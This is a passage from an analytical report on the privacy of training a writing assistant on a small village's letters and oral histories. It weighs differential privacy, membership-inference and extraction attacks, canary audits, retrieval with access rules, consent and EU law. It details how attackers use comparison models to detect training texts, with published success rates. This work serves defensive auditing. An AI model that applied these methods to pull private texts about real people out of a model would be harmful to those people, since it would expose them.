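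Researchers disagree about how practical the definition is. *Correlated-Sequence Differential Privacy* (2025) says that finding the right noise is NP-hard, which limits current versions to toy-size releases. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Reduction for Pufferfish Privacy*, are more optimistic. An earlier method sets the noise by the largest shift a secret could cause, even if that shift is very unlikely. Their method averages over the possible shifts instead, and it improved the usefulness of the output by 47% to 87% on three real datasets. However, it adds noise to values such as a patient's glucose level, and training a language model is a far larger release.

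*Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) describes another problem for training: Pufferfish can fail completely when the same data is used twice. Suppose the only listed secret is whether Anna has epilepsy. A procedure could publish two complete archives of the village, one real and one invented, that differ on whether she has epilepsy, and always put the one in which she does first. Nobody can tell which archive is real, so the output reveals nothing about Anna and the procedure passes with ε = 0. If the procedure runs again, it invents a different archive, and the one that appears both times is real.

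This example is deliberately extreme, but DP-SGD uses the residents' texts at each of its 100 steps, so a definition whose guarantee can fail on the second use is unsuitable for training. Bai and colleagues proved that Pufferfish guarantees add up safely only if the procedure also satisfies conditions much like those of DP. In practice, the data holder would start from an ordinary DP method and work out how much stricter its ε must be, given how strongly people's data depend on one another. For the village, this would probably again require more noise than 300 people's data can outweigh.

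### True facts about a whole community

Differential privacy would leave the village as a whole exposed even if it protected every family perfectly. It is designed to allow accurate conclusions about a population, and in a small community such a conclusion may describe almost everyone.

In 1980, publicity about a study harmed the town of Barrow, Alaska, now called Utqiaġvik. Local officials had wanted a study of alcohol problems among the town's mostly Iñupiat residents, and researchers surveyed 88 people. On a standard screening questionnaire, 72% scored in the range that suggests alcoholism. The researchers announced the results at a press conference in Philadelphia, and national newspapers reported that alcohol was ravaging the community. Residents felt humiliated, and the publicity reportedly damaged the local government's credit rating. The study is now a standard case in teaching research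 ethics.

The reports could do this harm without naming anyone, and differential privacy would not have prevented it. About 63 of the 88 people had high scores. If the researchers had added noise at ε = 1, the published percentage would have been between 68% and 75% about 95% of the time, and the headlines would have been the same.

From 1990, researchers at Arizona State University collected blood from members of the Havasupai, a tribe of several hundred people who live in the Grand Canyon. The members understood that the blood was for a study of diabetes. Researchers also used it to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's ancestral migrations. The migration work contradicted the tribe's own account of its origins in the canyon. After a member learned of the other uses in 2003, the tribe banned the university's researchers from its land and sued. In 2010 the university agreed to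 pay $700,000 to 41 members and to return the remaining blood. Because the case settled, no court ruled on whether the researchers had wronged the tribe as a group.

The Havasupai case was mainly about consent, and differential privacy (DP) would have done little about the group's complaint. An estimate of the tribe's ancestry hardly changes if one person's blood sample is left out. This is the protection DP offers each person, but it also means that one member who objects can't prevent the result by staying out. Only a decision by the tribe could have prevented it, which is the argument for collective consent.

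Defenders of DP can fairly reply that it never guaranteed anything else. In *Individual Differential Privacy*, Soria-Comas, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2017) note that statisticians usually regard accurate conclusions about groups as legitimate. They retell a well-known example in which someone knows that a man is two inches taller than his country's average. Publishing the average then reveals his height, even if the survey never measured him. A rule against this would forbid publishing averages altogether. Kifer and colleagues also acknowledge this limit, and say that a person might strongly prefer that nobody had carried out the analysis.

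That reply is right about the definition, and communities often need such facts. If the village's wells are making people ill, the clinic should find out. But a national average covers such varied people that it usually reveals little about any one of them. Villagers may share a well, an employer and several great-grandparents, so a rate among them can easily be close to zero or 100%. Suppose the texts show that 240 of the 300 residents owe money to the same lender. Anyone who learns this from the assistant can guess that a given villager is in debt and be right four times out of five, even if that villager wrote none of the texts.

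Soria-Comas and colleagues would also drop the guarantee for families. Ordinary DP must hold between any two datasets that differ in one person, so the comparisons form a chain from 300 residents to 299, then to 298, and so on, which gives rise to the group privacy rule. Their alternative, individual DP, compares the real dataset only with those that differ from it by one person, so the chain ends after one step. The data holder can then often add much less noise. They argue that protecting groups was never part of the original intuition, and giving up that protection for less noise seems reasonable for a national survey. In the village, individual DP would remove the limited protection that a household of five still has at ε = 1.

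No choice of privacy unit will hide the debts of 240 people and still let the assistant learn anything from the other texts. To keep the assistant from revealing the debts, the association has to find the minutes and letters that mention the lender and leave them out of the training data.

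## Testing the trained model when there are few people to test on

The association can't list every secret its assistant might reveal, but it can attack the assistant and see what comes out. The most developed attack is membership inference, which tries to distinguish texts a model was trained on from texts it has never seen. Researchers usually run it on thousands of texts, half of them from outside the training data. A village of 300 has too few texts for this, and none that were left out of training.

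### Comparing models trained with and without a text

Suppose a neighbor has found a draft of a letter and wants to know whether Anna Weber sent it to the clinic. The simplest attack checks whether the assistant assigns the letter a low loss. This often fails because loss also depends on how predictable the text is. A polite thank-you note has a low loss even if the assistant never trained on it, and an unusual letter may have a high loss even if it was in the training data.

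The likelihood-ratio attack corrects for this. Tobaben, Ito and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning*, describe how it works. The attacker trains many comparison models on similar data, in the same way as the target model, and includes the text in about half of them. Each comparison model then assigns the text a loss, which gives the attacker two groups of numbers. The attacker fits a bell curve to each group, measures the target model's loss $t$ on the same text, and computes

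$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal N(t;\,\mu_{\text{in}},\sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{\mathcal N(t;\,\mu_{\text{out}},\sigma_{\text{out}}^2)} .$$

Suppose the models that trained on Anna's letter give it an average loss of 2.1 and the others give it 2.6, both with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the assistant's loss is 2.2, that value is about 6.5 times as likely under the first curve as under the second, so the letter was probably in the training data. The thank-you note might have an average loss of 1.2 whether or not a model trained on it, so its ratio would be close to 1.

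Training the comparison models takes the most computation. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 of them and used 128 per attack, because doubling that number improved the result by only 0.2%. Attackers of a fine-tuned model can save computation by comparing it with the public model its developer started from. Jun and No (2026), in *JUMP*, tested this on two diffusion language models, which fill in many missing words at once. The attack's average AUROC on the two models was 0.61 and 0.64 without the public model, and 0.90 and 0.94 with it. *Bayesian Low-Rank Posteriors for Scalable Membership Inference* (2026) describes another way to save computation, using snapshots from a single LoRA training run in place of many separate models.

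The village's small size makes comparison models quick to train. Pon's 430 passes took 11 hours on local hardware, so three passes over a similar amount of text should take minutes, and the association could train dozens of comparison models in a day.

### Why a good average score is not enough

If the neighbor has no draft and writes 200 versions of what Anna might have sent, at most one can be close to the real letter. An attack with a false positive rate (FPR) of 10% would flag about 20 of the wrong versions, so a flag would mean almost nothing. At an FPR of 0.1%, it would probably flag none of them. *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026) makes the same point about auditors, who need to keep false accusations rare. Researchers therefore report the share of members an attack catches at a fixed, low FPR, usually 1% or 0.1%.

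An attack with a higher AUROC can still catch fewer members at a low false positive rate (FPR). *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) compared several attacks on a Llama-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. An older attack had a slightly higher AUROC than the paper's new one (0.780 against 0.771), but at an FPR of 1% it caught 5.4% of the members, while the new one caught 9.4%.

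### How the risk grows as a dataset shrinks

Tobaben and colleagues measured how membership inference depends on the size of the dataset. They took image-recognition models trained on a large general collection, fine-tuned the last layer on smaller datasets, and attacked the results with 256 comparison models. They report the attacker's advantage, which is the share of members caught minus the FPR. It fell roughly with the square root of $S$, the number of examples per class (a class is a category of image the model learns to recognize):

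$$\text{advantage} \approx \frac{c}{\sqrt{S}} .$$

A simplified model explains the square root. Suppose a classifier just stores the average of each class's $S$ examples. Adding one example shifts that average by an amount proportional to $1/S$. The average also varies by chance, depending on the other examples, by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt S$. The attacker has to detect the shift against this variation, so the attacker's advantage is proportional to the ratio of the two, which scales as $1/\sqrt S$. The advantage is therefore about ten times as large with 300 examples per class as with 30,000.

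They also calculated how many examples per class would reduce the attack's success to the limit set by a differential privacy guarantee. At ε = 1 and a false positive rate of 1%, for example, the attack can correctly identify at most 2.7% of members. The table gives the number of examples needed in each of two classes.

| ε to match | Average, FPR 10% | Average, FPR 1% | Average, FPR 0.1% | Most exposed individual, FPR 10% |
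|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5,400 | 69,000 | 320,000 | 5.5 billion |
| 0.5 | 1,100 | 16,000 | 88,000 | 260 million |
| 1 | 160 | 2,700 | 19,000 | 7 million |

A village dataset with 300 examples per class would match ε = 1 at a false positive rate of 10% but not at 1%, where the square-root rule predicts that the attack would identify about 6% of members.

The last column describes the single most exposed example, and its figures are extrapolated far beyond the data. Growing the dataset from 300 to 30,000 examples cut the advantage against that example by a factor of about 3.5 instead of ten. A large population therefore protects the average person much better than it protects the person with the most unusual record.

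Tobaben and colleagues note that DP training often loses almost no accuracy on datasets large enough for ordinary training to be fairly safe, so DP reduces accuracy least on the datasets where it is least needed.

These numbers can't be applied directly to the village. The experiments used image classifiers, and a writing assistant has no classes. The counts also refer to examples, while each resident contributes ten. The attacker in these experiments knows nothing about the other training examples, and Tobaben and colleagues warn that the rule may not hold against an attacker who does, as a neighbor usually would.

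### Language models fine-tuned in full or with LoRA

Membership inference works poorly on language models trained on huge collections. Hayes and colleagues never reached an AUROC of 0.7 on models that saw each text once, with dataset sizes typical for the models. The attack worked better when a model saw texts more than once. On one small model, its AUROC was 0.620 after a single pass over the data and 0.744 after two passes over half as much data, which is the same number of words in total. Fine-tuning usually involves several passes over a far smaller collection.

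Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned models for three passes on 10,000 texts of 128 tokens each. That is close to the village's likely schedule, and the village's texts are about 130 tokens long. Their attack compares the fine-tuned model with the public one, using only the positions where the fine-tuned model's most probable word is wrong. The other positions reveal little because the public model was usually right there too. If the text was used in training, the probability of the correct word will still have risen at the positions where the model is wrong. The attack divides the sum of the increases in that probability by the sum of the decreases, and a high ratio suggests that the text was in the training data.

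The table compares the attack on the same news texts after full fine-tuning and after LoRA, showing the share of members caught at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Model | Weights | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama-2 | 7 billion | 99.0% | 17.6% |

LoRA helps a great deal, but its advantage shrinks from 55 times to six as models grow. The kind of text also matters. On another news collection, the attack caught 46.7% of the texts used to train a Llama-2 model with LoRA. If the village's assistant behaved like these two Llama-2 models, an attacker who held the exact texts could recognize between about 530 and 1,400 of the 3,000. The risk would probably be higher for the village, which has less than a third as many texts as these models trained on.

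*SoK* (Amit, Goldsteen and Farkash, 2024), an earlier review of fine-tuned text classifiers, also found that LoRA greatly reduces the risk with little loss of accuracy, and that combining LoRA with DP protects best. Larger batches (more texts per update) were associated with lower risk. Hu and colleagues found the opposite for DP training at a fixed ε, so this association is not a reason to use larger batches with DP-SGD.

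A low membership score does not rule out extraction. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between the two. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* reports a similar result for four small models, all trained with LoRA for three passes over data containing 800 planted email addresses and phone numbers. Scores that separated planted details from unplanted ones did not reliably identify which planted details an attacker could extract. At least half of the details with ten copies could be extracted from two of the models. A third model reached that rate only at 50 copies, and VaultGemma never reached it. Training with DP at ε = 5 stopped all extraction in these tests, while clipping gradients without adding noise only delayed it.

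### What membership reveals when everyone is in the data

Amit and colleagues give the standard reason to worry about membership. If a model is trained on data from loan applicants, anyone who can show that a person is in the data learns that the person applied for a loan. As long as all 300 of the village's residents are in the data, showing that a resident is in it reveals nothing new about them.

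Membership would matter again if the association trained a second assistant on only part of the village, such as the 20 people in an addiction support group, or if some residents refused to take part and wanted to keep their refusal private.

An attacker who wants to know whether a person's texts were used in training can combine all of them. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) tested an attack on a model's original training data. For scientific papers, the attack's AUROC was 0.50 on single sentences, 0.70 on whole papers, and 0.94 on sets of 500 papers. If texts are independent and scores are normally distributed, an attack with an AUROC of 0.60 on one text would reach 0.79 on ten texts from the same resident. An audit that tests one text at a time would miss this added risk.

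Checking whether a single text was in the training data is harder than the published detection rates suggest. Those rates assume that the attacker has the exact text, but a man who suspects his sister wrote to the clinic about a pregnancy can only guess at her wording. He also needs the probability the model gives each word, which an ordinary chat window doesn't show.

Even so, membership inference is worth running on the village's assistant, because it can detect traces of a text that the model would never reproduce verbatim.

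### Canary audits

A differential privacy guarantee limits how well any membership attack can do, so a successful attack puts a floor under ε. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) states the limit as

$$\text{share of members caught} \le e^{\varepsilon}\cdot\text{FPR} + \delta .$$

If an attack catches 17.6% of members at an FPR of 1%, ε must be at least $\ln 17.6 \approx 2.9$, leaving aside δ and sampling error. Auditors use this lower bound to check whether a program provides the ε claimed for it.

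Measuring both rates properly used to take hundreds of training runs. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) reduced this to one. The auditor writes $m$ canaries and flips a coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training data. After training, the auditor scores every canary, guesses "in" for the highest scores and "out" for the lowest, and may skip the rest. If training satisfies DP with δ close to zero, each guess is right with probability at most $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$, which is 73% at ε = 1. Too many correct guesses are evidence against the claimed ε.

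The number of guesses limits what even a perfect score can prove. With $r$ guesses, all correct, the largest ε that the auditor can rule out at 95% confidence solves

$$\left(\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}\right)^{r} = 0.05 .$$

| Guesses | What a perfect score proves | Correct guesses needed to show any leakage |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | ε is at least 2.25 | 20 |
| 100 | ε is at least 3.5 | 59 |
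| 300 | ε is at least 4.6 | 165 |
| 3,000 | ε is at least 6.9 | 1,546 |

With one canary per resident, an audit of a model that recites every canary word for word would prove only that ε is at least 4.6. If the association had trained with DP at a claimed ε of 8 and a bug had turned off the noise, no result from 300 guesses could reveal the bug. The audit is more useful at a claimed ε of 1, where 233 or more correct guesses out of 300 would contradict the claim.

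*Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (2026) describes an audit that used 200 canaries and 100 guesses to test a procedure that was supposed to satisfy ε = 4. As a check, the noise was removed entirely, which left no privacy protection. All 100 guesses were correct, but the audit still could not reject ε = 4. The paper estimates that the audit would need at least 2,000 canaries.

Real audits also fall short of these ceilings. Steinke and colleagues used 5,000 canaries on an image model trained at ε = 8 and could prove only that ε was at least 3.5. Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Ask Gauss*, raised the lower bound for ε = 8 to about 6.7 by using each canary's exact score instead of a yes-or-no guess, but their method needs to observe every training step. When Steinke and colleagues looked only at the finished model, which is all a neighbor would see, adding canaries did not always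 help. They could not get a confident result with too few, and the model could not memorize them all when there were too many.

LoRA makes audits harder to interpret. Hu and colleagues audited GPT-2 models trained at ε = 4 and ε = 8. They mostly got a meaningful estimate after full fine-tuning, but not always after LoRA. The LoRA models may have leaked less, or the canaries may have been too odd for LoRA to learn. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, address the second possibility. They prompt a language model to write texts that resemble the private data, at a high sampling temperature so that the wording is unusual. These canaries were easier to detect after LoRA than earlier canaries were, and nobody has to read the private data to write them.

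### No outsiders to compare with

To measure an FPR, a tester needs texts that could have been in the training data but weren't, and no one in the village was left out of the data to supply them. Puerto and colleagues describe early tests on language models that used texts written after a model's training ended as non-members. The attacks seemed to work because they picked up differences between older and newer writing. If a tester used letters from another village as non-members, an attack could similarly pick them out by their dialect.

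The association could leave some residents out of a test model's training data and use them as non-members, but there are at most 300 of them. With 300 people, the smallest measurable false positive rate (FPR) above zero is one in 300, or 0.33%, so the association cannot test against the 0.1% standard. Even an attack that wrongly flags none of the 300 could have a true FPR of up to 1%, at 95% confidence. Counting texts instead of people gives 3,000 non-members, but ten texts by one person resemble one another, so they provide less information than ten independent texts.

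There is also a theoretical reason to distrust audits with few outsiders. *The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing* (Haghifam, Smith and Ullman, 2025) studies a simple case in which a program publishes a noisy average of $n$ people's data. It proves that matching the best possible attack can take on the order of $n^2$ further samples from the same population. For $n = 300$ that is around 90,000 people, and the village has no further people to sample. Existing attacks use only about as many samples as the training data contain, so audits based on them may underestimate the risk.

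An outside attacker also has few people to sample, which is somewhat reassuring. But Haghifam and colleagues cite an earlier result by Dwork and others showing that an attacker who already knows how people's traits vary together needs far fewer samples, sometimes only one. A neighbor who has known the village for forty years may be closer to that attacker than to an outsider, though nobody has tested this.

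### A test plan for the village

The association can still learn a lot from four tests.

1. **Canaries.** Have a language model write 300 invented letters and stories in the style of the village, flip a coin for each, and add the chosen ones to a copy of the training data. Train a twin of the assistant on that copy with the same settings. Mitchell and colleagues prefer to put canaries into the final model, so that the audit covers what people will use, but a heritage assistant might then repeat an invented drowning as history. Repeat the test with four copies of each canary, to imitate a story told by four siblings.
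2. **Real texts.** Train 64 comparison models, each on a random half of the households, and use the likelihood-ratio attack to rank all 3,000 real texts by how easily it detects them. Splitting by household keeps one sibling's account from standing in for another's. Someone the residents trust should then read the most exposed texts and decide whether to remove them. Models trained on half the data will probably leak somewhat more than the final one, so this errs on the side of caution.
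3. **Extraction and disclosure.** Draw 30 residents at random, ask their permission, and have neighbors try to get their private facts out of the assistant.
4. **Recognition.** Give a neighbor 50 cleaned texts and the list of residents, and ask for a ranking of likely authors for each text.

The association should fix the number of canary guesses before it sees any scores. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) describes this as part of the standard procedure. Steinke and colleagues acknowledge that picking the best result from several settings overstates confidence. *PrivacyGuard* (2025), a ready-made auditing framework, can do the calculations.

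The fourth test adapts a method from *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (Huang, Haffari and colleagues, 2026). For each of 50 texts, the tester records how far down the neighbor's list the true author appears, then sorts the positions and takes the 46th smallest. If it is 3, the neighbor's top three names will include the author of another such text at least 90% of the time, so the cleaning fails k = 5. The method works well with small numbers, since a 90% guarantee needs only nine texts and a 95% guarantee needs 19. Huang and colleagues designed it for automated attackers, but it needs only a ranking, which a person can provide. The result holds only for that neighbor, so a cousin who knows more would need a separate test.

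A bad result from any of these tests is convincing even with few people, since 20 correct guesses out of 30 are enough to show that the model leaks. A clean result is much weaker evidence. If the neighbors in the third test learn nothing about any of the 30 residents, up to 27 of all 300 residents could still be exposed, at 95% confidence. If 150 of the 300 canary guesses are right, this attack can barely detect single texts like the canaries, but Anna's letter may be easier to detect than any of them.

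Clean results also go out of date as attacks improve. On the same Llama-2 model, fine-tuned on the same news texts, Ilić and colleagues' attack identified 46.7% of members at an FPR of 1%, while the strongest earlier attack they tested identified 15.8%. The association should keep its twin model, its canaries and the record of its coin flips so that it can rerun the first test whenever someone publishes a better attack.

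## Deciding whether to train and who may use the result

The association can use its test results to estimate how much its assistant leaks. The resulting harm depends on who can ask the assistant questions and whether the association can later reverse its decision to give them access. A weakness is a much bigger problem if anyone can download the model than if only 300 residents can use it on one machine in the association's office.

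### Five options, from least to most exposing

| Option | Leaks that remain | Can the association undo it? | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | Whatever people can read in the archive | Yes, by removing the text | Easy searching and help with writing |
| A general model that looks up documents under access rules | Exact wording, to people allowed to read it; scattered remarks about one person, gathered in seconds | Yes, from the next question onward | Fluency in the dialect |
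| A fine-tuned model on a local machine, for residents | Extraction and attribute inference by neighbors | Mostly, by retraining without the text | Use by people who have moved away |
| A hosted service for outsiders | The same attacks, by anyone with an account | Partly; it can close the service but not recall the answers | Knowing who is asking |
| Published weights | Every known attack and every future one, with no record of attempts | No | Any later change of mind |

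If no model is trained, a searchable archive and a short timeline would still answer many questions about local history. But residents who want help with a letter may then paste it into a commercial chatbot, which sends any medical details in it to a company outside the village.

Running a fine-tuned model on a local machine keeps it from strangers, but the neighbors who can use it know more about one another. A local model lets the association correct mistakes. A company that trained on trillions of words can't start again whenever someone objects, but the association could retrain a LoRA on the remaining texts in minutes. Retraining removes a text's influence completely, which unlearning can't guarantee. However, anyone who saved the old file can find out what somebody withdrew by checking which texts became less probable under the new one. The association should therefore keep the files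 away from users and process several withdrawals at once.

A hosted service hides the weights, and its operator can limit questions. In the earlier example, a passage comes out once in about 580 sampled answers. At 20 questions a day, one account has a 64% chance of seeing it within a month, but fifty accounts could ask 1,000 questions in a day. Limits like this mostly slow extraction so that somebody has time to notice it. Outsiders also include former residents and estranged relatives, who know as much as neighbors do.

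Publishing the weights lets linguists and other speakers of the dialect build on them. But anyone with the file can compute the probability the model assigns to any sentence, compare the model with the public one it was fine-tuned from, and try better attacks as they appear.

### Why lookup can follow access rules and trained weights cannot

Lookup, or retrieval-augmented generation, keeps the village's texts in a database and doesn't train a model on them. When a resident asks a question, a program searches only the texts that resident may read and adds the relevant passages to a general model's prompt. The model answers from those passages and keeps nothing for the next user.

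Write $D_u$ for the texts that user $u$ may read, $q$ for the question, and $\theta$ for the weights of the general model. The answer comes from the distribution

$$p_\theta\big(\text{answer} \mid q,\ \text{search}(q, D_u)\big).$$

If a neighbor is not allowed to read Anna Weber's letter, the letter does not appear in this expression, so deleting it would not change the probability of any answer the neighbor can get. In differential privacy terms, the letter is protected from that neighbor with ε = 0 and δ = 0. This protection requires no added noise and is as strong for 300 people as for 300,000.

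Fine-tuning replaces $\theta$ with weights computed from all the texts, and every user queries the same weights. Anna's letter isn't stored in a separate part of the file, so a program can't block access to it for some users. Training the model to refuse is weaker than blocking access, because a user can rephrase the request. The association could train a separate LoRA for each audience, but with five overlapping circles, such as the council, the choir and three families, residents could have up to 32 combinations of memberships. Each combination would need its own training run, and another whenever somebody joined or left.

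This suggests that a model trained on private text should use only texts that all of its users are already allowed to read. Under this rule, a residents' assistant could not train on a text that even one resident is not allowed to read. Anyone can use published weights, so a model whose weights will be published could train only on texts that are already public. The Brazilian language projects, which trained on dictionaries and schoolbooks, nearly meet that condition.

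The guarantee for lookup depends on its implementation. The program must apply the access rules before it searches, since a model that has already read a forbidden passage might repeat it. Many search engines also rank results by how rare a word is in the whole collection, so those word counts must come from $D_u$ alone. If the general model runs on a company's servers, the company receives every passage the model reads.

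Lookup gives no protection against people who are allowed to read a text, because they can ask for it word for word. Lookup also makes it easier to profile someone. A resident who would never read 3,000 texts could ask for everything in them about Anna, who is mentioned in about 20 texts by other people. To prevent this, the association would have to close some of those texts or block searches for living people.

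Access rules also suit a heritage assistant because its users want facts about particular people, such as who ran the ferry. In *Why Data Anonymization Has Not Taken Off*, Schneider, Bailie and Iacobucci (2025) argue that anonymization works only when the insight someone wants is much broader than the unit being protected, as when someone wants statewide statistics and the protected unit is the individual consumer. They recommend combining simpler measures, including vetting users, secure access systems, query audits and deletion schedules. Their advice is for companies, but the village could apply most of these measures with a list of members and a password for each.

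### Different answers for oral histories and clinic messages

Oral histories suit lookup because each teller, with the family, could open a story to the whole village, to relatives only, or to nobody until a certain year. For example, the ferryman's daughter might let everyone read about the drowning but let only the family read the sentence about her mother's remarriage. If the association also wants the assistant to write in dialect, it could remove repeated text from the stories open to every resident, train a LoRA on them for a few passes, and keep the LoRA on the local machine.

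Messages to the clinic should not go into any shared model. A lookup system could in principle let only Anna open her old letters, so that she could reuse them, but somebody has to run the database, and in a village that person is also a neighbor. Her letters are safer on her own computer and in the clinic's files, and the association would do best not to collect them. The invented letters suggested earlier can serve as writing examples for the general model.

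An outside linguist may want the oral histories as well. Genetics researchers face the same request for data they can't fully anonymize. *Epigenome data release* (Dyke, Cheung and colleagues, 2015) describes the usual arrangement, called controlled access. A committee reviews the applicant's credentials and plans and checks for ethics approval, and the applicant signs a contract that forbids re-identification. Critics find the process slow and opaque, and contracts are hard to enforce across borders. In a "safe haven", researchers instead work on the data inside a protected computer system and don't receive copies. The village could do this by inviting the linguist to use the association's machine.

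### Consent when a text concerns several people

Consent usually comes from the person who wrote a text, but the Icelandic cases showed that one person's data may expose relatives. Those relatives may agree if asked. Dyke and colleagues report that patients and families in rare-disease projects have willingly accepted the risk of re-identification once someone explained it to them.

However, asking everybody reduces the number of texts the association can use. If each text concerns its author and two other residents, and each resident agrees with probability $c$, independently of the others, all three agree for a share $c^3$ of the texts. With 90% agreement, the association could use 73% of its 3,000 texts, or about 2,190. With 80% agreement, it could use only about half. Relatives often agree with one another, so the real loss might be smaller, but stories about many people would still be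 the most likely to be excluded.

EU law lets people withdraw consent at any time, but the effect of withdrawal also depends on the option chosen. With lookup, the association deletes the text and the next answer no longer draws on it. With a local model, the text continues to influence answers until the next retraining. With published weights, withdrawal has no practical effect, so an honest request for consent would have to say that the decision is permanent. Under every option, withdrawal cannot take back answers that neighbors have already read.

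A resident's consent to a local assistant does not cover a public one, so the association should ask about each audience separately and ask again before it widens access.

### Communities that decide together

Individual consent can't settle questions about what a text reveals about the whole group, as the Havasupai dispute over blood samples showed. The Tenondé Porã decided as a community to suspend their writing project. Indigenous peoples have developed principles for such decisions.

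OCAP, which stands for ownership, control, access and possession, grew out of a health survey among First Nations in Canada in the late 1990s. Under OCAP, a community owns information about itself collectively, much as a person owns personal information. It controls every stage of research, from the choice of questions to the use of results. Its members can access data about themselves wherever it is held, and the community keeps physical possession of the data, which makes the other three principles enforceable.

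The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles in 2019. They are collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Data use should benefit the people the data come from, and those people should have authority over the data. Anyone who works with the data is responsible for showing how the work supports those people, whose rights and well-being should guide decisions from collection to reuse.

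OCAP bears more directly than CARE on how the model is deployed. Its possession principle favors running the model on a machine in the village over using a hosted service on someone else's servers, and publishing the weights gives up both possession and control. CARE puts less emphasis on where the model is stored, and could permit a public model that clearly benefits the community if the community has approved it.

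Te Hiku Media, a small nonprofit Māori radio station in New Zealand, has put such principles into a license. According to Tanner and Kerry, it turned down $45 an hour from Lionbridge, a US translation company interested in its hundreds of hours of annotated Māori audio, because it wanted the financial benefits of the language to go to Māori. It then wrote its own license, named after *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori idea of guardianship, which requires projects that use the data to benefit the Māori people as a whole. Tanner and Kerry also describe the Esethu Framework, whose license lets African-owned organizations use language data commercially and requires others to pay a fee.

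These licenses control who uses the data and who profits. They don't limit what a trained model might repeat, so they would protect the village's stories from a company better than they would protect Anna from her neighbor. They also work only against people who respect them or whom the community can afford to sue.

The principles need care when applied to the village, because a residents' association is not a people with its own government. A few families may dominate it, and the residents most at risk may not attend its meetings. A vote of 160 to 140 could reasonably stop the village from publishing a model, but it could not replace Anna's consent to the use of her letter. It therefore makes sense to require consent from both the community and the person concerned for anything that leaves the village.

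### When withholding data does the harm

Withholding data can also hurt a small group. In *Dying in Darkness*, Schmit, O'Connell and colleagues (2025) argue that US health agencies endanger American Indian and Alaska Native communities by withholding or de-identifying data that Tribal health authorities are legally entitled to see. Agencies commonly delete small counts before sharing a table. The Native population in any given area is usually small, so the deletions fall mostly on Native patients. If four people in a village of 300 caught an illness from the same well, a rule against publishing counts below five would hide a rate of 1,333 per 100,000. In a city of 300,000, the same rate would mean 4,000 cases, which the rule would allow agencies to publish.

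Their main case is syphilis in South Dakota, where the rate among Native people rose by 6,821% between 2019 and 2022. In March 2023, at the direction of 18 Tribal leaders, the Great Plains Tribal Epidemiology Center asked the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) for help. The state health departments did not supply all the necessary data until November, months after the CDC team arrived, and the data had no names. Between March 2023 and January 2024, doctors in South Dakota diagnosed syphilis passed on from the mother in 46 infants, 41 of them Native.

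In March 2024 the state agreed to share identifiable records. The CDC returned in April, and in eight days of fieldwork the teams treated 62 people, six of them pregnant. Schmit and colleagues call access to names the most significant difference between the two visits. The comparison is imperfect, because the first team had come largely to describe the outbreak and the second to trace contacts. But contact tracing requires knowing who is infected, so the second, more useful visit would not have been possible without the names.

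This is a strong argument against treating de-identification as harmless, but it doesn't support training a model on the clinic messages. Schmit and colleagues want identifiable records to reach health authorities that answer to the community, under rules on confidentiality and security. They call the community's informal permission for this a social license and cite the CARE principles as a way to earn it. In the village, the clinic and the health authority should have the names of people who fall ill, but the assistant should not.

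Withholding language data has a milder drawback. Tanner and Kerry point out that a community that keeps its language entirely offline also goes without translation and editing tools. The village could reduce this drawback by publishing a word list and recordings made for the purpose by people who know that strangers will hear them.

### When EU law treats a model as anonymous

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers personal data but not anonymous data. The Irish regulator asked the EDPB whether a model trained on personal data still contains any. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB (2024) concluded that such a model is not always anonymous and that regulators must decide case by case. For a model to count as anonymous, it must be very unlikely, for every person in the training data, that somebody could extract that person's data from the weights or obtain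 it through questions, even by accident, given the means they could reasonably use.

Some models can be judged not anonymous without testing. The EDPB considers that a model can't be anonymous if its developer designed it to give out personal data about people in its training set. An assistant trained to answer questions about named living villagers would be one example. The GDPR doesn't protect the dead, so the ferryman falls outside it, but a story about him can still count as his daughter's personal data if it affects how others treat her.

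For other models, regulators look at measures such as data filtering and differential privacy, and at the results of attacks. Passing a test is evidence only of resistance to the attacks in that test. The Opinion allows that a model only employees can reach may need less testing than a public one. That makes sense when the employees don't know the people in the data, but in the village, insiders are the attackers most likely to succeed because they do know them.

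#### Who counts as able to identify someone

In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU considered comments that a bank's shareholders and creditors had submitted to the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency for failing banks. The Board had passed the comments to an outside firm with codes in place of names. According to Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice Clarifies the Concept of Personal Data*, the court ruled that such data may or may not be personal, depending on circumstances such as whether the recipient can reasonably identify the people. The same file can therefore be personal data for one holder and anonymous for another. The Board still had to tell the commenters who would receive their comments, because it could identify them when it collected the data.

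In its 2026 draft guidelines, the EDPB applies this to an example similar to the village's problem. A research institute keeps a table of diagnoses with each patient's sex, year of birth and partial postcode. Friends and relatives who knew a patient was in the table could find that patient's entry. The institute may leave friends and relatives out of its assessment because access is tightly restricted and a leaked copy is extremely unlikely to reach them.

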